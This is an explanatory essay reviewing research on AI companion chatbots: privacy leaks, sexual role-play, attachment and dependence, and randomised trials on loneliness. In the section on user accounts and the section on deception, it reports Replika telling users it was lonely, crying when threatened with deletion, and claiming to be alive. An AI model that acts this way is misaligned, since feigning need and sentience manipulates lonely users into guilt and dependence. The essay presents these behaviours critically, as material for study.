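In 2024 a hacker stole the database of Muah.AI, a service for making sexual companions. The database linked about 1.9 million email addresses to the prompts people had written for their characters, and some of those prompts described the sexual abuse of children. In 2025 the security news site Cybernews found that two other apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left more than 43 million messages from about 400,000 users on a server without a password.

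The Muah.AI leak was worse for the individuals in it, because many email addresses contain a real name. People can't undo the publication of their fantasies the way they can change a stolen password. Running an open-weight model on one's own computer avoids the company's database, though few people have the hardware or patience for it.

### The case for adult use

Defenders of sexual role-play see it as an interactive form of the erotic novel, which adults may lawfully read. No other person has to take part or be at risk. Kieserman and colleagues, who want platforms to support healthy exploration, suggest that people may use characters to explore stigmatised interests privately. The dangerous, possessive male characters who alarm outsiders are also common in romance fiction, whose readers don't necessarily want such a partner.

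Critics reply that a novel doesn't adapt to its reader or sell the next page at the moment of greatest interest. Gupta and colleagues worry that a reader who asks for a story and gets exactly that never encounters another person's imagination. One Character.AI user wrote, "I will never find a partner as perfect as my chatbot was". Another concern is what people rehearse, since 22% of the popular characters involved violence or abuse and 18% involved an unhealthy attachment, such as jealousy or obsession.

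These studies didn't test whether such role-play changes what people expect or accept from a human partner, so the worry about rehearsal is still a guess. The objection to selling and tuning is better founded, but it applies equally to a companion that never mentions sex. Neither is a good reason to ban explicit role-play for adults, but both are reasons to make it opt-in, stop companions from using it as a sales pitch, and store as little of it as possible.

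Kieserman and colleagues suggest that Character.AI let users hide intimate characters, or label them with tags and warnings as the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own does. People may overlook the warnings, though, and because a tag describes only the character card, the model can still turn an innocent story romantic. A companion would also need to respect the user's choice in every reply, even after the message stating that choice is no longer in the context window.

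## Why do people become attached, and when is that harmful dependence?

A user can become attached to a companion that never flirts. Psychologists have four main explanations for this, which differ on which product features matter and which users are most likely to become attached.

### Why a chatbot can feel like company

The oldest explanation is that people respond to social cues out of habit. Reeves and Nass, in *The Media Equation*, reported that people are polite to computers and treat machines with female voices differently from those with male voices. People also rated a computer tutor higher when they were in front of it than when they weren't, according to Aharoni and Fridlund (2007). Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people apply these social rules mindlessly, without first deciding that the machine is like a person. If so, a companion chatbot needs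 little more than fluent language and a name to get a social response from almost anyone.

Later researchers have had trouble finding the effect. The tutor result comes from *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), and a similar experiment with a robot in 2020 failed to reproduce it. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) concludes that people no longer treat desktop computers as social actors (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"). *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that people aged 43 to 51 still respond to computers socially but people aged 18 to 29 don't. The habit may fade as a technology becomes familiar, so it might still apply to chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers. But young adults use companions the most, so automatic politeness probably explains little of their attachment.

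A second theory concerns anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human feelings and motives in things that aren't human. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) argues that people anthropomorphise more when their knowledge of other people seems to apply, when they want to understand what something will do next, and when they want company. Doyle's thirty years on the ferry make it easy for Sam to think of him as a person. His odd remarks give Sam a reason to wonder what he is thinking, and Sam will wonder more after a lonely week.

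In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues ran five studies to test whether people anthropomorphise things out of a wish to understand them. People anthropomorphised more when the researchers made something nonhuman seem less predictable. Companion chatbots are unpredictable by default because language models rarely give the same answer twice.

The two theories seem to imply different effects from reminding users that a companion is an AI. A reminder should change little if Sam's responses are automatic, because Sam already knows Doyle is an AI, but it might weaken those responses if they depend on Sam attributing feelings to Doyle.

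The third explanation is self-disclosure. People become closer as they tell each other more about themselves, and a companion gives users many chances to confide. *Replika in the Metaverse* describes interviews with 18 Replika users whose conversations started out superficial and became more emotional as their trust grew. It also describes an experiment in which 98 people chatted online. Those who believed they were confiding in a chatbot benefited as much as those who believed they were confiding in a person, and talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts.

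On this account, memory is the most important feature. When Doyle asks how the meeting with Priya went, Doyle is following up on something Sam disclosed earlier. Mitsuku, an older chatbot, lacked this kind of memory. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) cites research that found its users didn't come to see it as a friend, partly because it had no shared history with them. Replika also told users about its own supposed worries and hopes, which encouraged them to share theirs.

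The last explanation, attachment theory, began as an account of the bond between infants and their caregivers. De Freitas argues that users' relationships with companions show all four usual signs of attachment.

| Sign | Meaning | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity maintenance | Wanting to stay close | Some of 14 interviewed Replika users kept the app open while they worked |
| Separation distress | Sadness or longing when the other is gone | Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet |
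| Safe haven | Seeking comfort when upset | 12% of 1,060 American teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support |
| Secure base | Feeling safe enough to explore and pursue goals | 18% of the same teenagers used companions to practise social interactions |

Some of this evidence is weak. People also keep the radio on while they work, and practising a conversation with a chatbot doesn't mean the chatbot makes someone feel secure. De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative.

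Comparing how close people feel to different chatbots gives more convincing evidence. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Replika's design may cause some of that difference, but people who want a close relationship are also more likely to choose Replika.

In attachment theory, availability matters most. People become attached to those who seem safe and reliable, and *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that users don't have to worry about annoying a companion by contacting it too often. De Freitas argues that companions combine constant availability with validation and apparent empathy, so they should produce unusually strong attachment. If a companion also appears to need the user, the attachment should be stronger still, because the user then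 gives care as well as receiving it.

The theory also predicts differences between users. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) describes people high in attachment anxiety as fearing rejection and seeking intense closeness, and people high in avoidance as uncomfortable with intimacy. An anxious user might value a companion that answers at 3 a.m., while an avoidant user might value being able to close the app.

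### Attachment that starts with a task

People may often form relationships with chatbots by accident, while using them for something practical. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyses the most popular posts in a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members for people with AI partners, and finds that the relationships typically began this way.

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare becoming attached to an AI to making a friend at work. Suppose Sam asks ChatGPT to help write a tense email to Priya and mentions having slept badly because of her. The reply is sympathetic as well as useful, so next time Sam starts by talking about the bad night's sleep and may never get to the email. About 3% of conversations with general-purpose assistants involve emotional support, but there are so many conversations that this is still a large number.

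The Reddit evidence describes how people who already had an AI partner came to have one. It can't show what share of people who use a chatbot for emails will become attached to it, and that share could be tiny.

### Attachment, heavy use, dependence and addiction

Attachment is an emotional bond with a companion chatbot. Heavy use means spending a lot of time with one. Users are emotionally dependent when they rely on a companion for comfort, find it hard to rely on it less, and this reliance causes distress or displaces other support. Behavioural addiction is compulsive behaviour that resembles drug addiction.

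If Sam talks to Doyle, a companion chatbot, for two hours every night but happily goes without him on holiday, that is heavy use. If Sam misses him on holiday, Sam is also attached. Sam is emotionally dependent if Sam has tried and failed to cut down, can't calm down without Doyle, and has stopped phoning a sister who used to help. A researcher looking for addiction would also ask whether Sam needs longer and longer sessions to get the same relief.

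Researchers measure all of these mainly with questionnaires.

| Subject | Questionnaire | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | Chatbot Intensity Scale | "Character chatbots have become part of my daily routine." |
| Attachment | Chatbot Intensity Scale | "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available." |
| Emotional dependence | LLM-D12, relationship items | "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion." |
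| Addiction | Internet Addiction Test, short version | "How often do you neglect household chores to spend more time on-line?" |

The first two items both come from a seven-item scale that *Living with AI Companions* (2026) used with Character.AI users. The scale also covers minutes of use per day and pride in using chatbots, so a high score could mean several different things. The Experiences in Human–AI Relationships Scale, one of the measures in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), measures attachment more specifically. It adapts the ideas of attachment anxiety and avoidance to AI.

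The LLM-D12, a questionnaire on dependence on large language models, has six items on relationships and six on practical reliance, such as feeling less confident about decisions without the model. Each is rated from 1 to 6. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) tested it on 386 people in Spain and confirmed that the two kinds of reliance are distinct. But about four in five mainly used ChatGPT, so the results are less informative about people who use Replika.

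Tran and colleagues also stress that dependency in their sense needn't be a problem. Another relationship item is "I share details about my private life with it". Sam could strongly agree with that and still sleep well and see friends every weekend, so a high score doesn't by itself establish emotional dependence as defined above.

Most other scales borrow from addiction research and look for signs such as constant preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms and loss of control. Tran and colleagues object that someone who uses a chatbot to save time and someone who uses it to cope with loneliness can get the same score. The scales also overlap. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) used several together and had to remove duplicate items.

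Figures for how many users are "dependent" mean little without an agreed threshold. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed "light to moderate" dependence. *Impact of media dependence* reports an average dependence score of 3.29 out of 5 among 428 Replika users and concludes that most can balance the app with real life. But that score is slightly above the middle of the scale, and an average doesn't show how many people are struggling.

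A user who speaks warmly of a companion chatbot may be content, dependent or both, so the quality of the relationship isn't enough to tell whether the attachment is harmful. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms.

### What users write about their companions

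Users' own descriptions can show how dependence feels and what keeps it going. Laestadius and colleagues searched Reddit's Replika community for posts that mentioned mental health. They removed irrelevant posts and coded the remaining 582 by hand. These posts came from 500 accounts and were written between June 2017 and April 2021.

One study of users of the chatbot Replika defines "emotional dependence" as excessive attachment that continues even though it makes the person unhappy, a term taken from research on human couples. The study distinguishes this from dependence on social media by role-taking, in which users consider Replika's needs and put them ahead of their own wishes. One user felt guilty about not chatting enough and imagined Replika sitting by her phone, waiting. Another felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a depressed Replika but couldn't delete it because it was their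 best friend.

Replika encouraged this by telling users that it was lonely and missed them. One Replika "began to cry" when its user said they were going to delete it. Some users compared their Replika to an abusive partner, but the same displays of need made other users feel valued. One said that they and their Replika helped each other "get through the day".

Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, with some posts containing both. These counts don't show that Replika harmed more people than it helped, because the researchers searched for words such as "depressed" and "suicidal", and people often go to forums when something is wrong. Several suicidal users wrote that Replika had helped them a great deal, and one called it a "lifeline". They rarely credited the app's therapy exercises and more often mentioned its company.

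*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to study a far larger set of 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. The model found 8,207 interactions between a user and a companion, and assigned the companion a role in each, most often friend (36%), romantic partner (31%) or coach (13%). It then looked for six signs from a well-known model of behavioural addiction: preoccupation, mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse.

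The model detected disruption, such as damage to relationships or work, most often with coaches (25% of interactions), followed by guardians (19%), which warn users about risks, and friends (17%). Romantic partners ranked lower, though one might expect them to disrupt people's lives the most. People may give more weight to a coach's advice and suffer when it is bad. Or they may look for a coach because their lives are already in trouble. A single post isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

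The signs of addiction are loosely defined. One user blushed and couldn't concentrate at work after sending an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito. Agarwal and colleagues count this as two signs, preoccupation and mood modification, though a text from a human boyfriend could easily have the same effect. They also relabel tolerance, the need for increasing use, as "attachment to chatbot", so their figures for attachment don't measure the bond that De Freitas describes. In a small check, the model's labels for the signs matched human judgements 80% of the time.

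### What shows up in the conversations

Forum posts leave out users who never write about their companions. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, avoided that problem by reading donated chat logs from Character.AI and Replika. They excluded logs made up entirely of fictional role-play, which left 114 logs from 110 adults.

Their taxonomy separates how people rely on a companion from what happens to them as a result. Relying on a companion for comfort isn't a problem in itself, but it becomes overreliance when it is compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's independence. The researchers listed 14 behaviours related to overreliance and 35 possible harms, and three to five people coded each log.

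At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the logs, and at least one harm appeared in 10.5% (12 logs). This gap supports the idea that most reliance does no visible damage, although the 63.2% also includes a lot of ordinary conversation.

| Behaviour | Logs, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 58 |
| Shares details of private life | 35 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 22 |
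| Relies on it for emotional support | 16 |
| Lets it judge emotional matters | 13 |
| Treats it as the only one who can meet a need | 5 |
| Feels no need to talk to others | 5 |
| Returns compulsively | 1 |

The researchers counted a user who asked a companion about its "life as a spy" as treating it as genuine. The behaviours that best fit their definition of overreliance are near the bottom of the table. Five logs contained 61% of the user messages showing any of the 14 behaviours, so strong reliance seems to be concentrated in a few people.

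Chat logs are also likely to miss compulsive use. Among the 63 people whose logs had usable dates, half had logs covering about two and a half hours or less. And if Sam stops phoning a sister, the log will show it only if Sam tells Doyle.

The harms varied widely. When one man told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful, it asked for his name, and he was furious that it wasn't listening. A woman in a romantic relationship with her companion felt guilty for not giving it more time, though she also credited it with keeping her alive. Nguyen and colleagues found that harms often occurred alongside overreliance, but part of that overlap is true by definition because they also counted "dependency" and "attachment" as harms.

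### Disputes that evidence could settle

Critics argue that AI companions replace human relationships. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) reviews this concern and others, including the worry that people will come to expect too much of human partners. De Freitas suggests that users may also give a companion the care they would otherwise give to other people.

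Defenders reply that many users had few relationships to replace. The lonely users in Laestadius and colleagues' study generally wrote that they were lonely before they tried Replika, and some thought it had improved their social skills. Researchers can test whether chatbots replace human relationships by following users over time. In a trial that Shi and colleagues describe, four weeks of short daily conversations with ChatGPT about personal matters reduced people's stated preference for confiding in humans by 10.3%, though people may not act as they say they prefer to.

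A related worry is that companions make people less tolerant of friction, because they are never busy or in a bad mood as friends sometimes are. Shi and colleagues argue that once people get used to such reliable support, returning to human support feels harder. But people in Huang and colleagues' study used chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations, which might prepare them for the real ones. Companions can also cause friction; one woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study told hers that she felt blamed for her relationship problems. A good test would be whether long-term users give up on friends sooner after an argument than similar people who don't use companions.

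### Disputes about values

The charge of deception is partly factual. Replika told some users that it was "real" and "alive", and its maker advertised that it "genuinely cares about you". Defenders answer that users know they are talking to a chatbot, and most users do seem to know. The users in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) became deeply attached while denying that the chatbot had real human qualities. One of the Replika users wrote both that "she's not real" and that they "really" loved each other.

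But people felt guilty about neglecting a companion even when they knew it was an AI. So the defenders' answer addresses false beliefs, but not the question of values, which is whether a company may profit from guilt it has no good reason to cause. Sam can enjoy Doyle's complaints about the cold as fiction, but it is much harder to defend a companion that claims to be alive when a user sincerely asks.

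Another defence is that adults may choose their own comforts, and that some have no better option. When one woman's companion encouraged her to see a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one. Laestadius and colleagues argue that the harms of dependence shouldn't be judged without considering the benefits to people who have no alternative. Critics reply that lonely people are easy to exploit because they have no alternative. Both can be right, since a companion can help its users while the company that runs it exploits them. Evidence can show whether lonely users are better off with a companion than without one, but people will still disagree about how much it is fair to charge them or how hard to press them to stay. The argument from adult choice doesn't extend to children.

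Finally, some defenders see "addiction" as a label for a pleasure that other people dislike. The burrito example partly supports them, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that calling a behaviour overreliance can involve assumptions about how people ought to seek comfort. Relying on the user's own judgement is one way to reduce this problem. If Sam wants to spend less time with Doyle and keeps failing, something is wrong, whatever other people think of chatbots.

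That test doesn't settle the case of someone who has drifted away from friends and is happy to have a chatbot instead. Researchers could find out whether such people's health suffers. If it doesn't, a questionnaire still can't determine whether their lives have become worse, because that depends on what makes a life good.

Intervening can also do harm if it disrupts a relationship that someone finds supportive. Nguyen and colleagues propose requiring stronger evidence for more intrusive measures. By that standard, a few messages might justify having Doyle ask what Sam thinks before giving advice, but not cutting off Sam's access to Doyle.

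## Do companions relieve loneliness or deepen it?

People who use companion chatbots are often lonelier than people who don't. De Freitas reports that in a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% were lonely, compared with 53% of students in similar groups. This may be because lonely people seek out chatbots, or because chatbots make people lonelier, for instance by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends.

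Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with a one-off survey. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people in a village are lonely, and that companions have no effect on loneliness. Lonely people are more eager to try one, so 30% of them do, compared with 10% of everyone else.

| | Use a companion | Don't use one |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 60 | 140 |
| Not lonely | 80 | 720 |
| Share who are lonely | 43% | 16% |

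The users are more than two and a half times as likely to be lonely as non-users, although the companion hasn't changed how anyone feels. Researchers call this selection, and it can make a helpful product look harmful. If companions ended loneliness for 10 of the 60 lonely users, 36% of users would still be lonely, more than twice the share among non-users.

A randomised trial avoids the problem by choosing at random who uses the companion. The groups then start out about equally lonely, so a difference at the end comes from the companion or from luck. Researchers often report the result as an effect size called d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. A d of 0.2 is small. An improvement of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to being less lonely than about 58% of people in it.

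### Relief right after a chat

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that companions help. In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned adults to different ways of spending 15 minutes and asked how lonely they felt before and after, on a 100-point scale. Chatting with an AI companion lowered average loneliness from 33.5 to 26.8 (d = 0.25), and chatting with another participant had almost the same effect (d = 0.24). Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and people who sat alone without a phone or computer became lonelier.

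These groups were small, with 37 to 58 people each, and the researchers excluded about half of their recruits for failing a comprehension check. The results held when the researchers included them. Participants' expectations that a chat would help are unlikely to explain why they reported less loneliness, because they had predicted less relief from the companion than they later reported.

A larger experiment with 1,381 adults tested what makes a chatbot comforting by giving GPT-4 different prompts. One prompt created a caring companion, another a formal assistant that gave no emotional responses, and a third a tool that handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant (d = 0.38 for the difference), and the tool had no effect. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the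 assistant.

A prompt can therefore make a large difference to how much comfort people get from the same model. But the assistant in the experiment was unusually cold. ChatGPT normally responds to a sad user with some sympathy, so the results probably exaggerate the difference between a companion app and an ordinary assistant.

The relief doesn't seem to build up. In a third experiment, 314 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only answered the loneliness questions. The chatbot users' average loneliness score fell by about six points during a chat (d = 0.20), but most of that relief was gone by the next day's session. Over the week, loneliness declined slowly in both groups, and at least as quickly in the group without a chatbot. De Freitas, who led the experiments, now describes the benefit as acute rather than durable.

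### Several weeks of daily use

Most longer trials have not found a lasting benefit. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a summary from the University of British Columbia, describes one with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, the students texted another first-year student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive chatbot, or wrote one sentence in a journal. They filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire at the start and on day 15.

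404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a two-week study in which students texted a stranger, talked to a chatbot, or wrote in a journal. Loneliness fell only among those who texted a stranger, by around 9%. Students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal, but they were no less lonely at the end of the two weeks.

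The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people also need to give support, and students showed far less empathy towards the chatbot than towards a human partner. Another student can also offer things a chatbot can't, such as an invitation to a study group. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details when the trial ended.

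The human pairs had an advantage because they met briefly in person before texting. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement. But that was equally true of the students who texted a person, and their loneliness still fell.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games, a nonsocial activity. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. According to De Freitas, the word games were also more habit-forming than Replika four weeks after the trial. So ten minutes a day with a companion isn't habit-forming for most people, at least when they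 start at a researcher's request.

Some participants did think Replika had affected their social lives. People who wanted company tended to see it as more humanlike, and those who did reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano call this a possible cause for concern. But their measure captured only the size of an effect, so someone who thought Replika had greatly helped a friendship scored the same as someone who thought it had greatly harmed one. Selection is also a problem, since researchers can't randomly assign people to see a chatbot as humanlike.

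A trial can also miss an effect because it has too few people. With n people in each of two groups, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly

d = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n).

Guingrich and Graziano's trial had about 91 people per group, so the smallest effect it could reliably detect was a d of about 0.41. If Replika had a lasting effect of 0.2 in either direction, a trial of this size would detect it only about one time in four. Adjusting for each person's initial loneliness improves those odds, but the trial could still miss a small benefit or harm. The student trial, with about 99 people per group, had much the same limitation.

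A French trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. By the same formula, that is enough to detect a much smaller effect, a d of 0.05. In the trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual.

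The participants who had the conversations enjoyed them, but by the end of the month they were lonelier than the control group, less satisfied with their lives and more prone to depressed feelings. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. These differences can't be due to selection, because participants were assigned to the conversations at random. They can't be due to the season either, because both groups went through the same winter weeks. AEA RCT Registry's *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* dates the trial to January and February 2026.

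This is the strongest evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can make people lonelier. But a trial this large can find a statistically significant change that is too small for most people to notice. The control group also had no daily task, and talking about personal problems every day may lead people to dwell on them, whether they talk to a chatbot or write in a diary. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. A third group that kept a diary, like the one in the student trial, would have helped to show how much of the harm came from the AI.

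De Freitas cites a longer trial, which he co-wrote, that did find a benefit. For six weeks, college students had access to a companion designed to improve their wellbeing and not just to keep them company. Compared with students who didn't get the app, they became less lonely and felt more connected to their university. The trial doesn't show whether a journal or a daily message from a human would have worked as well, but it suggests that a companion's design matters.

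### When people choose how much to chat

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups for four weeks. The groups differed in whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and in whether conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can compare kinds of use but can't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one. News reports still often cite it as evidence that chatbots cause loneliness.

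The researchers found no significant differences between the groups in loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. (An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had reported some.) But people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, whichever group they were in.

The study assigned chatbots at random but let participants choose how long to use them, so the second finding, which people tend to remember, doesn't show that heavier use makes people lonelier. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might chat more and feel lonelier because of the breakup. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive were also more likely to become dependent on it, but this too could be due to the kind of people they were.

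Following the same people for longer can help show whether loneliness or companion use came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. They surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

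The result depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected later. Folk has described the effects as small and similar in both directions, according to 404 Media.

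Both things may happen. Sam might turn to Doyle after a lonely month and then make less effort to see other people. But comparing people with their own earlier answers only rules out differences that stay constant, such as shyness. A breakup or a move to a new city could still increase both chatbot use and loneliness. Folk and Dunn also describe their analyses as exploratory and caution against strong conclusions.

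The evidence on a dedicated companion product is similar. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. A quarter of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their relationship with chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used Character.AI intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship a year later, even after the study accounted for their original reason for using it.

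How much people used the chatbots at the start had no significant direct link to their wellbeing a year later. The researchers did find an indirect link through time spent with other people. Users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive at follow-up reported 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. In turn, each standard deviation of in-person time went with about 0.14 standard deviations of wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the size of the link:

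−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing.

Adding the remaining link between current use and wellbeing, which wasn't statistically significant, brings the total to about −0.08. Both figures are very small, but they are averages, and some users may be affected much more.

The order of events is also unclear. The researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether people first chatted more and then saw their friends less. Someone who lost touch with friends for another reason might fill the time with Character.AI. Also, 63% of the original users didn't complete the second survey, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Heavy users were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but this can't fully make up for the missing answers.

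### What users report about themselves

In a survey that was part of the Stanford study of donated Character.AI chats, people who used the chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the correlation as −0.47, where −1 is the strongest possible negative correlation.

A correlation of −0.47 would be a very large effect. If about 12% of users chatted mainly for companionship, it would put them around 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else. The figure is more likely to be the gap itself, about half a standard deviation, which is still much larger than the links in the one-year study. But it comes from a single survey, so much of the gap could be due to which people choose to chat for companionship.

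Users who revealed more about themselves to the chatbots also had lower wellbeing. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* calls this striking, because confiding in people tends to have the opposite effect. The researchers suspect this happens because a chatbot can't share personal experiences in return and may respond badly to emotional subjects. A simpler possibility is that people who are having a hard time have more to confide.

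Replika users have also reported large benefits. In the survey of 1,006 student users, 30 wrote that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. They volunteered this when asked how the app had affected them, so others may have had the same experience without mentioning it. These 30 students were also more likely than the rest to be depressed.

These accounts are worth taking seriously, but they can't show how many people Replika has helped on balance. Suicidal thoughts often come and go, and some of the students might have recovered without Replika or found help elsewhere. A survey of current users also leaves out people who deleted the app because it upset them. The 3% figure therefore reflects what some users believe Replika did for them, not how well it prevents suicide.

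### The results side by side

In the first eight studies in this table, researchers assigned people to groups. In the last four, people used chatbots as they wished.

| Study | People and length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 54 adults with a companion, 15 minutes | A person, YouTube or nothing | Less lonely after the chat (d = 0.25), much as with a person (0.24) |
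| De Freitas and colleagues | 1,381 adults, 15 minutes | An unemotional assistant | Larger fall in loneliness with the companion (d = 0.38) |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 adults, 7 days | Answering questions only | Less lonely after each chat (d = 0.20), with no build-up |
| UBC | 296 students, 2 weeks | A journal or a human peer | No fall with the chatbot; about 9% with the peer |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 21 days | Word games | No significant difference |
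| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 4 weeks | Other kinds of chatbot use | No significant difference; heavier users did worse |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 adults, 28 days | Life as usual | Lonelier, less satisfied and more often alone |
| College trial cited by De Freitas | Students, 6 weeks | No app | Less lonely |
| Folk and Dunn | Over 2,000 adults, 1 year | The same people over time | More use predicted loneliness on one of two measures; small effects |
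| *Living with AI Companions* | 439 Character.AI users, about 1 year | Lighter users | Slightly lower wellbeing through less in-person contact (−0.02) |
| Character.AI survey described by Stanford HAI | Adult users, surveyed once | People with other main uses | Lower wellbeing among those seeking companionship (−0.47) |
| Replika survey cited by De Freitas | 1,006 students, surveyed once | None | 3% said it halted suicidal thoughts |

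### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people would have done instead of talking to a companion. In the 15-minute experiment, one alternative was sitting alone without any device, which made people lonelier, so almost any conversation would look good by comparison. The French control group carried on with their normal lives, including dinners with friends. Sam probably benefits from talking to Doyle instead of sitting alone, but may end up lonelier if those talks replace phone calls to a sister.

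The choice of human partner also matters. The 15-minute experiment compared the companion with an anonymous online worker whom the participant would never meet again, and the two did equally well. The student trial paired people starting at the same university, who could become friends. A companion may match a conversation with a stranger but not offer what a new friend does.

The studies also measure different kinds of loneliness. In the short experiments, people reported how they felt a few minutes after a pleasant chat. In most of the longer studies, they answered questions about their lives in general, such as whether they were close to anyone. Yutong Zhang, one of the Stanford researchers, compares AI companionship to a "social snack", which eases hunger but doesn't replace a meal. That fits the week-long experiment, in which people's relief had mostly worn off by the next day.

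Assigning people to use a chatbot solves the selection problem, but it means studying people who might not have chosen to use one. The French participants presumably included many people who would never have confided in an AI, and some may have found the daily conversation a chore. Someone who chooses Replika probably expects to enjoy it and might benefit more, but might also chat for three hours a night, which could do more harm than one conversation a day. The trials therefore estimate the effect of ordinary people taking up the habit, not the effect on people who already have it.

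The trials also tested different products. Only Guingrich and Graziano's assigned people to one of the well-known companion apps. The French participants picked their own AI tools, and other researchers built their own chatbots, which they had no commercial reason to tune for engagement. The 15-minute comparison with YouTube, run in April 2023, used a version of GPT-3, a much weaker model than those in today's companions. A better model might be more comforting, but people might also be more likely to choose it over friends.

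On balance, the evidence suggests that chatting with a companion does relieve loneliness, but only briefly. There is little evidence that ordinary companions reduce loneliness in the long term, and the French trial gives some reason to expect a lasting increase when people use AI for personal conversations every day. The results from the college wellness app suggest that some designs might do better.

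### Who might benefit

An average can hide opposite effects. If a companion made 75 out of 100 people one point lonelier and the other 25 three points less lonely, the average change would be zero. Several studies suggest that users do differ this much, but they can't yet show which users benefit.

In the survey of 404 companion users, the amount of use didn't directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad), the size of people's social networks and problematic use were better predictors. Some of the survey's seven groups of users seemed to gain social confidence, while others seemed at risk of becoming more isolated.

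In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially, three quarters of them mainly through general assistants such as ChatGPT. They sorted the users into five groups, from those who treated the AI mostly as a tool to those who had an intimate bond with it. People in the closer groups felt much more cared for by the AI and connected to it, but the groups differed only slightly in overall loneliness. Evidently, people can feel cared for by a companion without being satisfied with the rest of their social life.

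People could also form close bonds with the AI without believing it had a mind, which complicates Guingrich and Graziano's suggestion that companions affect people's relationships through users' tendency to see the companions as humanlike.

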